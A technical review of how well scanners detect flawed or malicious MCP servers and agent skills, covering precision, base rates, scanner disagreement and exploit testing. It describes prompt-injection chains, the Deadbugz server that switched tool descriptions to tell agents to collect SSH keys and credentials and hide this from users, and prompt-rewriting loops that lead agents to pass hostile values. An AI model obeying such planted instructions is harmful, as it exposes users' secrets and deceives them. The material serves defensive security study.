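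### Five scanners on the same 100 servers

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP and four other scanners on the same 100 servers, then tried to reproduce each reported effect in a sandbox.

| Scanner | How it works | Findings | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Fixed rules applied to code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Language-model analysis | 191 | 70 | 37% |
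| Cisco's scanner, in source-code mode | Compares code with descriptions | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Plain language model | Reads the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model with extracted code and fixed checks | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Each scanner made its own kind of mistake. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that no input could reach or that other code guarded. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as information leaks. The plain language model proposed attacks across several tools without identifying any file or other data that could connect the tools. One of the two findings from Cisco's scanner was about code that didn't belong to any tool the server offered. Some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed findings could only be tested with a login or a storage service that the testers didn't have, so a few may be real.

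The other scanners found real flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, despite its higher precision. SCAN-MCP missed 43 of the 70 single-tool flaws confirmed for AI-Infra-Guard, 44 of the plain language model's 58, and 5 of Semgrep's 27. Adding the 44 flaws that the plain model found and SCAN-MCP missed to SCAN-MCP's own 105 gives at least 149 single-tool flaws in these servers, so SCAN-MCP found at most about 70% of them. SCAN-MCP and the plain model had only 14 single-tool flaws in common, even though they used the same underlying model. A team that runs one scanner should therefore expect to miss many real flaws, even if nearly all of that scanner's alerts are right.

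The 83% calls for caution, partly because Zha and colleagues built the winning scanner. Their confidence interval of 77–89% also treats the 150 findings as independent, although many came from the same servers, so the real uncertainty is larger. More importantly, their sandbox test also confirms findings about command tools that work as intended, so some confirmed findings may be capabilities rather than vulnerabilities.

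Much of SCAN-MCP's precision comes from filters that discard findings with weak evidence. Without the filters, the scanner produced 519 findings, of which 168 (32%) were real. With them, it produced 150, of which 124 (83%) were real. The filters removed 325 findings that nobody could confirm, but also 44 of the 168 real ones (26%).

Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of missing a flaw compared with the cost of checking a false alarm. A team that turned the filters off would have to check 369 more findings to get the 44 extra flaws, or about eight for each. Pellew and Raza score scanners with a standard formula that makes this choice explicit:

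F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and a higher β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, the two count equally. Pellew and Raza prefer β = 3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision.

With the 168 known flaws as the total for recall, SCAN-MCP scores 78 out of 100 with its filters and 49 without them at β = 1. At β = 3, the order reverses, with scores of 75 with filters and 83 without. Pellew and Raza's own ranking also reverses with β. Their company's scanner beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7 at β = 3 but loses by 52.4 to 60.9 at β = 1. A buyer who sees only one such score should ask which weighting produced it.

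### The Trend Micro sweep

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a larger search, in which the security company Trend Micro used language models to look for flaws in more than 19,000 public MCP repositories. An agent based on Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers read a few of these reports and found that the agent was flagging every potential issue, despite instructions not to. They asked the same model to reassess the list more critically, and it kept over 15,000.

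They then took a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to another agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They reviewed those by hand and judged 93 to be exploitable, which is 21% of what the agent kept and 4.1% of the sample. The most common flaws among the 93 were SQL injection (26%), ways to run code remotely (22.5%) and access to files outside the intended folder (19%).

The other 345 findings failed for different reasons:

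- In 56.4% of the 438, the agent had overlooked the context. For example, it reported that SQL injection would let an attacker write to a database when the server already allowed such writes.
- In about 17%, it reported missing authentication. The researchers had told it to ignore this because most MCP servers don't have any.
- In 5.3%, the flaw existed but an attack was very unlikely.

Most of the context errors seem to come from not considering what an attacker would gain, though the researchers may have rejected too many findings for this reason. Some of the rejected findings concerned local servers that communicate over stdio. The researchers reasoned that anyone able to send input directly to such a server would already have more serious access. But an agent can pass a stranger's text to a local server, so the stranger may not need that access. Oliveira and Fiser accept a version of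 this point, noting that an attacker who controls the model's replies could exploit such a server. About 17% of the context group, or some 42 findings, involved running code. If all of them were exploitable in some deployment, the share of real findings in the sample would rise from 4.1% to 5.9%.

A more basic problem is that the researchers multiply the share of findings that were real (4.1%) by the number of repositories (19,000) to get about 770, and conclude that around 4% of repositories have an exploitable flaw. They should have applied the rate to the 15,000 or so findings from which the sample was drawn, which gives about 610 exploitable flaws. Several of these can be in one repository. The 93 confirmed flaws apparently came from 68 repositories, and at that ratio 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories at most, or 2.3% of the total.

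That figure is still too low if the Claude agent rejected real flaws. Nobody checked the 1,849 findings it rejected, and the researchers assume that it kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) suggests that the low end of that range is plausible. It tested filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it wrongly dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs, depending on the set-up. Another design, which dismissed a warning only if program analysis showed that the error was impossible, kept all 40 bugs. It removed 102 of the 160 false alarms, fewer than the filters that relied on the model's judgment.

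If the Claude agent kept only 60% of the real flaws, the corrected estimate rises to about 3.9% of repositories. Around 4% is therefore a reasonable guess for the share of flawed servers, although Oliveira and Fiser used a faulty method to reach it. Flaws that the Gemini agent never reported would raise the estimate further.

A scanner can also mislead the language model that reviews its output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to audit, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. The models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points when a missing safety check was falsely reported as present. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. In one test, verifying each note separately before the audit recovered 12 points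 for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not significant. In a pipeline of scanners, wrongly reporting that an input has been checked is therefore more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

### When scanners flag nearly everything

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers. AI agents repaired code from public repositories until the servers ran, and more than 37,000 of them can be tested while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

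The hand check covered individual alerts, and a server with ten alerts has a real problem if just one of them is right, so half or more of the servers could still have a real problem. The 96.89% may come from pooling the results of several scanners, so it doesn't show that most servers are dangerous. Five scanners that each flagged half of all servers at random would together flag 96.9% of them.

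An alert that nearly every server receives does little to distinguish flawed servers from sound ones. Suppose 4% of servers are flawed and the scanners flag every flawed one. Since they flag 96.89% of all servers, the probability that a flagged server is flawed would be 4% divided by 96.89%, or 4.1%. A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from the alert about whether a server is flawed.

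By contrast, Kraishan's pattern rules flagged only 15.2% of servers. The two studies examined different servers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. As Kraishan notes, differences between published rates may depend as much on how the scanners are tuned as on the servers.

### How base rates change the value of an alert

The same scanner can look useful in a test and be nearly useless in practice, because the share of alerts that are right depends on how common flaws are. If p is the share of servers that are flawed (the base rate), d is the share of flawed servers that the scanner detects, and f is the share of sound servers that it wrongly flags, then:

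precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The share of a scanner's alerts that are correct depends partly on what proportion of the scanned servers are flawed. Suppose a scanner detects 35% of flawed servers and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones. Developers often test scanners on equal numbers of flawed and sound servers. With 5,000 of each, this scanner would raise 1,750 correct alerts and 1,250 false ones, so 58% of its alerts would be correct. If only 4% of 10,000 servers were flawed, the same scanner would correctly flag 140 of the 400 flawed servers and wrongly flag 2,400 of the 9,600 sound ones, so only 5.5% of its alerts would be correct.

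| Share of servers that are flawed | Correct alerts per 10,000 servers | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,750 | 1,250 | 58% |
| 10% | 350 | 2,250 | 13% |
| 4% | 140 | 2,400 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 35 | 2,475 | 1.4% |

Real scanners can do worse than this. Sun and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner, which judged servers mainly by their descriptions, on 130 flawed servers and 130 sound ones. It flagged 35 of the flawed servers (27%) and 32 of the sound ones (25%), so 52% of its alerts were right. If only 4% of servers were flawed, 4.4% of its alerts would be right, compared with 4% for servers picked at random.

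MCPSafetyScanner, in which AI agents act as attacker and auditor, was also tested. It flagged 47 of the flawed servers and 56 of the sound ones. It is more sensible to conclude that its alerts carried no useful information in this test than to treat an alert as a weak sign that a server is sound. This is partly because the scanner often treated ordinary file access as evidence of an attack.

The test is somewhat unfair to both scanners. It classed a server as "sound" if two experts had found no exploitable flaw of the kind the study covers, in which hostile input reaches a sensitive operation. If a scanner had correctly reported a missing login on one of these servers, the test would have counted that as a false alarm. The researchers also had to convert MCPSafetyScanner's written reports into yes-or-no answers.

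Sun and colleagues' own program, which tries an attack before reporting a flaw, flagged none of the 130 sound servers. This is a strong result, but 130 servers are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 2%. At that rate, if 4% of servers were flawed, about a third of the program's alerts would be wrong. Its 92% detection rate is probably inflated, because the program itself originally discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers.

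Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing which alerts to check first. Suppose they use the inventory and the exposure review to pick out servers that pass strangers' text to a powerful tool, and 20% of those servers are flawed. If the 35% and 25% rates still apply, 26% of the scanner's alerts on them will be right, instead of 5.5%.

### What a clean scan establishes

A lack of alerts can be just as uninformative. In the 4% example, the scanner raises no alert for 260 flawed servers and 7,200 sound ones, so a server that passes the scan still has a 3.5% chance of being flawed, only slightly less than the 4% chance it had before the scan.

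*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured this weakness on programs written by language models. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged only 4.2–5.6% of them. On another, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of one DeepSeek model's applications, which researchers had shown to be exploitable.

A low miss rate can also mean many missed problems when a scan covers many files. Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and judged that two had a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%. The full scan covered 248,817 files and produced 4,719 findings, many of them false. If the 120 files are typical, about 4,000 of the unflagged files have a real problem, which may be more than the scanner correctly found. This estimate is based on only two files, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly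 1,200 to 14,000.

Some code never gets scanned. Kraishan read at most 40 files from each repository and could not get code for a third of the servers in the registry. SCAN-MCP skipped tools whose handlers it couldn't identify. A report that shows no findings for such a server or tool should make clear that its code wasn't scanned.

Scan results also go out of date. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but moved to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so to find out whether a server's tools have changed since the last scan, a reviewer has to fetch the current tool list and code and compare them with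 the version the scanner read.

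## Malice: why scanners of skills and tools disagree

The scanners described so far look mainly for honest mistakes, while others try to identify packages built to do harm. A malicious package doesn't need a vulnerability, because it acts with the permissions of the user who installed it. It doesn't need unusual code either, since backing up a file and stealing one can involve the same operations.

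### One pattern, three kinds of package

Many programs identify themselves to an online service with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Users often store the key in an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the machine can read. A weather skill that reads its key this way and then makes a network request could be any of at least three kinds.

| Skill | What it does with the key | Sensible response |
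|---|---|---|
| Honest and powerful | Sends it to the weather service, as its documentation explains | Limit what the key can do |
| Honest but flawed | Sends it to any address the caller supplies, so hidden text on a web page could redirect it to a stranger | Fix the code |
| Malicious | Sends a copy to the skill's author | Remove the skill and replace the key |

A rule that looks for the two operations matches all three, and benign skills can account for most of its alerts. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, 29 of which name a key, token or similar credential in their settings. An August 2026 scan reported 34 critical findings in 11 of the skills. Of these findings, 28 came from three rules that fire when a package both reads an environment variable and makes a network call.

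Kassis and colleagues, who maintain the library, consider this pattern a systematic false positive. They are probably right about most of the 28, since eight of the 11 skills openly name a credential in their headers. But they are judging their own work, and their published checks, which confirmed none of 33 critical findings, cover an earlier scan. They exclude a fourth rule about data theft from this judgment because one of its findings was genuine.

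To tell the three kinds apart, a reviewer has to find out who runs the server that receives the key and whether the skill's advertised job requires sending it there. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell malice from carelessness. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique from Lin and colleagues, who rewrote openly harmful code to look like an ordinary programming flaw. A skill's author caught using this technique could plausibly claim to have made a mistake.

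A powerful tool can also hide malice elsewhere in its package. The security company Koi describes a package with a tool for running commands that worked as advertised, but the package also opened two reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. A reviewer who tested the tool could have correctly judged it powerful but not malicious, and still missed that the package was malicious.

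### What marketplace flag rates measure

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scans flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub (which serves the OpenClaw agent), 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the individual scanners behind the ClawHub and Skills.sh figures and added two more, Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analysis by GPT-5.3.

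| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |

Cisco's scanner flagged nearly the same share of skills in both marketplaces, so much of the gap between 46.8% and 23.0% probably comes from the choice of scanners. But the GPT-5.3 analysis found a larger difference, and ClawHub may well have more questionable skills. Its skills also include scripts more often, at 44.1% compared with at most 15.7% elsewhere.

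A flag also doesn't mean that a scanner judged the skill malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's ratings of 67,453 skills as of May 2026. ClawHub rated 25,504 of them (38%) as suspicious but only 206 (0.3%) as malicious. The 46.8% probably counts mostly skills that ClawHub would call only suspicious, so it isn't a good estimate of the share of malware.

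Counting by repository inflates the numbers further, because a repository with many skills has more chances to be flagged. On Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one of the marketplace's scanners, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, 61.4% did.

The scanners seldom agree on which skills to flag. Of 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five scanners examined, 8,402 had at least one flag. Of these, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five. That is still far more agreement than would be expected if each scanner flagged skills at random at its actual rate, in which case all five would be expected to agree on fewer than one.

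### Reading the surrounding repository

Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether the project around a skill could explain an alert. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming on its own but makes sense in a repository for a cloud-deployment tool. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had rated high risk and sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository containing it. They could download 2,887 of these pairs. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

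This is good evidence that many alerts have an innocent explanation in the surrounding project, but much weaker evidence that only 0.52% of flagged skills are malicious. The analysis excluded ClawHub, the source of the 46.8% figure, because its skills have no GitHub repository to read. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub.

The model received little of each project, at most 200 lines from the main documents and 100 lines from each of three other files. The 15 cases are those in which the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable project could pass. An attacker can also write a respectable-looking project to go with the skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge.

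Two researchers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories to be benign. With only 18 checked, the malicious share could still be as high as about 15%.

An attacker can also take over a harmless repository. The researchers found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories, which an attacker could have recreated under the same names. Anyone who then installed one of those skills would have received the attacker's version from the original address.

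### Scanners that examine different things

ClawHub uses three scanners, and Koc and colleagues found that all three flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills (0.69%). Of the skills with any flag, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners examine different things. VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about 70 antivirus engines, which mainly recognize known malware. A static analyzer looks for risky patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the skill's instructions and declared capabilities could lead an agent to do. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, explain that a SkillSpector finding often reflects how much damage a skill could do, not evidence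 of abuse.

ClawHub's rating comes from a language model that is given all three scanners' results, so these figures don't measure accuracy. If that model relies on VirusTotal to recognize malware, VirusTotal will appear to be good at finding it.

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that generates a voice message and sends it through the workplace app Feishu, passing an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner reports a high-severity credential risk and blocks the skill. SkillSpector reports that the skill lacks warnings for users, rates this as medium severity and passes the skill. Socket and Agent Trust Hub also pass it and report nothing about the token. Other programs can sometimes read the commands running on a machine, so Snyk's alert may well describe a real flaw. The alert isn't evidence of malice, but a user who sees only "blocked"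 and "passed" can't tell whether a scanner found a security flaw or signs of malice.

Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' reports on 386 marketplace skills by translating each alert into a common list of mechanisms, such as running code or tampering with dependencies. Of the 773 distinct pairs of a skill and a mechanism in the reports, 618 (79.9%) came from only one scanner. They also tested 317 skills already labelled malicious with Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner called Caterpillar, and 682 of the 828 pairs (82.4%) came from only one scanner.

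Some of this disagreement is only a difference in wording. In one malicious skill, a single command downloaded and ran a script. Cisco's scanner labelled this a supply-chain attack and Caterpillar labelled it data exfiltration, so the study counted two mechanisms, each reported by one scanner. The true rate of disagreement about what a skill does must therefore be lower than 80%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

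### Reviewers who can't agree

People who can read the whole skill also disagree about malice. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) present a detector based on attention, the weight a language model gives to each piece of text while it processes the rest. They reasoned that a hidden instruction has to attract a model's attention to work. A small model therefore reads the skill and ranks its passages by the attention they receive, and a more capable model judges the top five.

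The researchers searched 134,934 skills, and two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as dual-use and 27 as false alarms, and couldn't agree on the other 121. The dual-use skills were mostly security testing tools, which are offensive by design but don't attack their own user. The false alarms included test files containing fake credentials and skills that warn people about malware.

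Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, counting 131 malicious skills among the 158 that they agreed were either malicious or false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills are only 36% of all 359, but the share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious. A better detector could not remove this uncertainty, because measuring precision requires a right answer for each skill, and the reviewers had none for a third of them.

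The detector still caught 68 of 82 malicious skills disguised as ordinary tools, while the same capable model caught only 37 when it read each skill in full. One disguised skill claimed to back up credentials securely but uploaded the user's private keys. Long stretches of harmless documentation apparently distracted the model from passages like that.

Public collections of labelled skills also disagree. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 collections and found 34 skills labelled malicious in one and benign in another. That is few among nearly 10,000 skills, but most appear in only one collection and so could not have conflicting labels.

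### One scanner, four sets of results

Newer tests give very different results even for the same scanner. The table shows four results for Cisco's Skill Scanner, including one from *SkillSentry* (2026), which presents a competing scanner.

| Test | What counted as a flag | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert, without a language model | 91% | 55% |
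| Truong-Le and colleagues | An "unsafe" verdict, with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| *SkillSentry* | The scanner's verdict, with a language model | 97% | 54% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | A high or critical alert, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The scanner may not have changed much between the first test and the last. In the last test, Wang and colleagues used different skills, ignored alerts below high severity, and supplied only each skill's main instructions, so the scanner couldn't see scripts stored in other files. SkillSpector, tested in the same way, caught none of the 839 malicious skills. These results are a reason to be wary of that configuration, but they don't reliably show what either scanner can do with a complete skill.

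A comparison can also favor a detector built by the people who run it. Etteib and colleagues' detector caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. But the skills came from flags the researchers had reviewed, many of which their own detector had raised. Their detector also flagged 7 of the 13 benign skills in the sample, while the other two scanners together flagged one.

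High scores on familiar data may not carry over to new skills. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same collections as its training data. On collections it hadn't seen, it flagged 62.4% of benign skills, apparently because it treated an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scores above 0.98 out of 1 with the strongest models, but the team behind the scanner also built the benchmark.

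Watching what a skill does seems to help more than reading it again. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try each skill in a sandbox, carrying out the safe steps and recording any dangerous ones it skipped. They then asked the same language-model system for verdicts based on different sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
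| Contents and code-scan alerts | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

With only code-scan alerts, the system became more cautious about calling a skill malicious and missed most of the malicious ones. With sandbox records, it missed fewer and raised fewer false alarms. The test was small, and nobody had independently checked many of the skills labelled benign, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct.

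*SkillSentry* helps distinguish power from malice by checking whether an effect, such as a file leaving the machine, disappears when the skill is disabled, and whether the advertised task requires that effect. It reports catching 96% of harmful skills and flagging fewer than 5% of benign ones. The check can't show whether an unnecessary upload was malicious or careless.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 skills it processed, or 0.16%, were malicious. If that were the true base rate, about one in 380 flags from Cisco's scanner would be correct at the rates in the first row of its table. For Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, it would be about one in 62.

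### Malicious servers that pass

Scanners of MCP servers can have the opposite problem and miss malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* defines twelve kinds of attack, according to which part of a server carries the malicious content, and generates ten servers of each kind. The scanner mcp-scan caught only 4 of these 120 servers.

All four servers that mcp-scan caught had malicious tool descriptions. The scanner mainly examined tool descriptions and largely skipped a server's other parts, including its start-up code and launch settings. AI-Infra-Guard, which read the code and settings, caught more than half of the servers. It found all ten with malicious start-up code but none of the ten that impersonated a trustworthy server through a misleading name or description.

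Detecting only 4 of the 120 servers is strong evidence that a clean result from that version of the scanner meant little, but it isn't a general detection rate. The researchers built the servers from a small set of parts, including ten malicious tools and seven pieces of malicious start-up code, so many of the servers shared the same attack. The scanner has also changed since then.

Attackers can also split an attack into parts so that no single part looks clearly malicious. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 3,944 malicious skills, includes some whose instructions tell the agent to download a file that a bundled script later runs. A scanner that judges the instructions and the script separately may pass both, because the instructions can look like ordinary setup and the script like an ordinary loader.

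### Delayed payloads

An attacker can also add malicious code after a tool has been reviewed. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) describes postmark-mcp, a server for sending email that worked as promised through 15 versions. The next version added one line that copied every email to the developer's server. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. A scanner that passed any of the first 15 versions would have been correct about that version's code.

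*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes an August 2026 campaign of the same name that used a malicious MCP server called productivity-suite. The server offered two harmless-looking tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it, and counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it changed the tool descriptions and prompt templates it sent to the client, without needing an update. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

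Fogel made three harmless text requests to the live server and then received the malicious instructions. A tester who tried each of the server's two tools once would have seen nothing wrong. The instructions matched source code that the attacker had published on GitHub, so a scanner that read the code could have found them without making any calls. But the user of a remote server normally can't check that it runs the published code.

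The attacker tried to spread the server through 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer projects, all within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden local script, and two were directory listings. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them, and the report identifies no victims. Fogel showed that the server sent the instructions but did not show that an agent obeyed them. The evidence of malice is still strong, because a text formatter has no legitimate reason to ask for SSH keys, wait until the fourth request to do so, or tell the agent to keep quiet.

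The two attacks call for different precautions. Staying on a reviewed version would have protected a postmark-mcp user but not a Deadbugz user, because the Deadbugz code contained the attack from the start. Fogel recommends that client software store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This would catch the altered tool descriptions in Deadbugz. The client would need to check prompt templates in the same way. Neither check would reveal a handler that began copying emails while its description stayed the same.

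## Exploitability: showing that an attack works

Exploitability is whether a given attacker could produce the harm under given conditions. In the Deadbugz case, the question is whether an agent would have obeyed the instructions. When an agent makes the tool calls, the conditions include the model it runs on, because text that hijacks one model may have no effect on another.

### Attacker, configuration and model

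The attacker's access determines how an attack starts and how many tries the attacker gets. Someone who can call a server directly may be able to send thousands of inputs in an hour, while someone who can only email the user gets one try for each email the agent reads. The configuration includes the server's version and permissions, the other tools connected to the agent, and whether a person approves each call.

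Whether an attack works can depend on the model's configuration alone. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document its developer published with the model). In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

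A complete claim might read, "A stranger who emails the user can get this agent, running this model with approval prompts off, to delete a file in 6 of 20 tries." If the operator changes the model or turns the prompts back on, somebody has to run the test again.

### The chain of conditions

Bytebot's file-writing tool, which puts an unchecked path into a shell command, is a convenient example. Suppose an attacker's web page contains a hidden request to save a file, with a path built to run a command. The attack works only if all of these things happen:

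1. The agent reads the page, so the hidden text enters the model's context.
2. The model follows the request and picks the file-writing tool, although bytebot has 16 tools, some with overlapping functions.
3. The path survives any checks. The model may tidy it before making the call, a person may refuse the call, and another handler might reject the path.
4. The sensitive operation runs, which here means that the shell receives the path.
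5. A harmful effect follows, such as a command running with administrator rights in the container.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier links held. Suppose the agent reads the page in 50% of sessions, the model picks the tool in 20% of those, and the path survives in half of those. If the operation then always runs and causes harm 80% of the time, the attack works in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 4% of sessions.

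A tester who calls the handler directly skips the first two links and the model's tidying. If the handler has no checks of its own, that tester would cause harm in 80% of attempts. That rate is right for an outside attacker who can call the server over the internet, but 20 times too high for one who can only plant text on a web page.

*The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, describes tests with an instruction hidden in a log that an AI system might retrieve. Such an attack may fail only because the system never retrieves the poisoned log, so the project measured retrieval separately. In one set-up, the poisoned log reached the model in every run and still caused no breach. In another, with more logs and repeated poisoned ones, poisoned content again reached the model every time, and 1.2% of the attacks succeeded. Retrieval failures therefore don't explain the low success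 rates in these runs.

### Three levels of assurance

Zha and colleagues sort SCAN-MCP's results into three levels to separate tested results from untested ones. A candidate is a path within one tool or across several that passes the program's fixed checks. A reported finding is a candidate with an attack drafted by a language model and a prediction of the attack's visible effect, such as a new file, a started process or an outgoing network request. It becomes a confirmed finding when a person reproduces the predicted effect in an isolated virtual machine.

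On the sample of 100 servers, the model drafted 470 attacks. Filters rejected 320 of them, and people tried to reproduce the other 150. The 27,123 findings from the full run are all at the middle level. Setting the prediction before the test is useful because otherwise a tester can count almost any odd behavior as a success.

Even the top level leaves out the model, because the testers called the tools themselves.

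### How VIPER-MCP tests the model's part

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to test whether an agent will carry hostile input to a sensitive operation. It first uses data-flow analysis to list suspect tools, with the type of flaw in each and the line of code where the flaw begins. It then tries to trigger each flaw with ordinary language.

A language model first writes four test prompts in different styles, for example presenting the request as a step in a routine workflow or as the diagnosis of a fault. An agent connected to the server receives each prompt and chooses which tools to call. Hooks added to the server record every call to the sensitive function and the values passed to it, so testers don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

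Another model scores each attempt twice, from 0 to 10. The structure score, S_str, is high if the agent called the intended tool, and the parameter score, S_par, rises as the hostile value gets closer to the sensitive function. To choose which prompt to develop next, the program uses:

F = S_str + S_par − ρ − κ

The penalties ρ and κ grow by 0.5 each time the program picks a particular prompt or a prompt aimed at the same suspect path. This keeps the program from working on only one promising prompt. If the agent used the wrong tool, the program rewrites the story around the request. If the agent used the right tool but the value didn't get through, the program changes only the value.

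This feedback accounts for much of the program's success. The full program could trigger a flaw in 120 vulnerable servers. That number fell to 77 when the researchers had it pick the next prompt at random, and to 86 when they replaced the two kinds of rewriting with a single general one.

One case shows why a single attempt is a poor test. The context-sync server has a Git tool that inserts a path into a shell command. In the first round, the agent called the right tool but supplied an ordinary path. By the third round, the testing program had found a value of the right form, but the agent escaped its special characters, which made it harmless. The agent passed the value on unchanged only after several more rewrites, and the eighth round produced a visible effect.

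No rule required the agent to clean the path, and a change of wording was enough to stop it from doing so. A tester could easily mistake the cleaning for a security check, and one who gave up after four rounds would have recorded a failed attack on an exploitable tool.

At the end of each round, VIPER-MCP has a model grade the outcome on a scale from no meaningful progress, to hostile data reaching the sensitive function, to the dangerous operation taking full effect. It counts the middle grade as a success, even if a missing file or program on the test machine prevents the final effect. This is reasonable for finding code to fix, but it leaves untested whether the operation would take full effect.

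### VIPER-MCP's results

Sun and colleagues ran the program on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers at publication. They required the strongest grade, an observed effect, for each of them. A CVE number adds some outside support because an assigner accepted the report, but the assigner doesn't have to repeat the attack.

The 106 vulnerabilities affect at most 0.27% of the repositories, but this is a poor measure of how common flaws are because the search was narrow. It covered only command injection, request forgery and access to files outside the intended folder, in servers written in JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. It also excluded tools meant to run commands, and could test only servers that started successfully.

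In the comparison described earlier, VIPER-MCP missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%) and flagged none of the 130 sound ones. MCPSafetyScanner missed 63.8% of the vulnerable servers, and Cisco's scanner missed 73.1%. Including 67 vulnerable servers that VIPER-MCP had itself found lowers its miss rate. All ten misses involved types of flaw that it doesn't cover, so they must be among the other 63 vulnerable servers, where its miss rate is about 16%. This is still far lower than either competitor's overall rate.

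Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results in *ToFu*, where they ran VIPER-MCP on 273 servers while evaluating their own program. VIPER-MCP's data-flow stage flagged 48 servers, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11. Four of the 11 were in tools meant to run code or commands supplied by the caller, and Sun and colleagues' own rules exclude such tools. In one case, the agent used a tool for running AppleScript to read a system file, and the judge model accepted this as an exploit.

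Four false alarms among 273 servers is a rate of about 1.5%, which is consistent with finding none among 130 servers. But those four make up over a third of the confirmed exploits.

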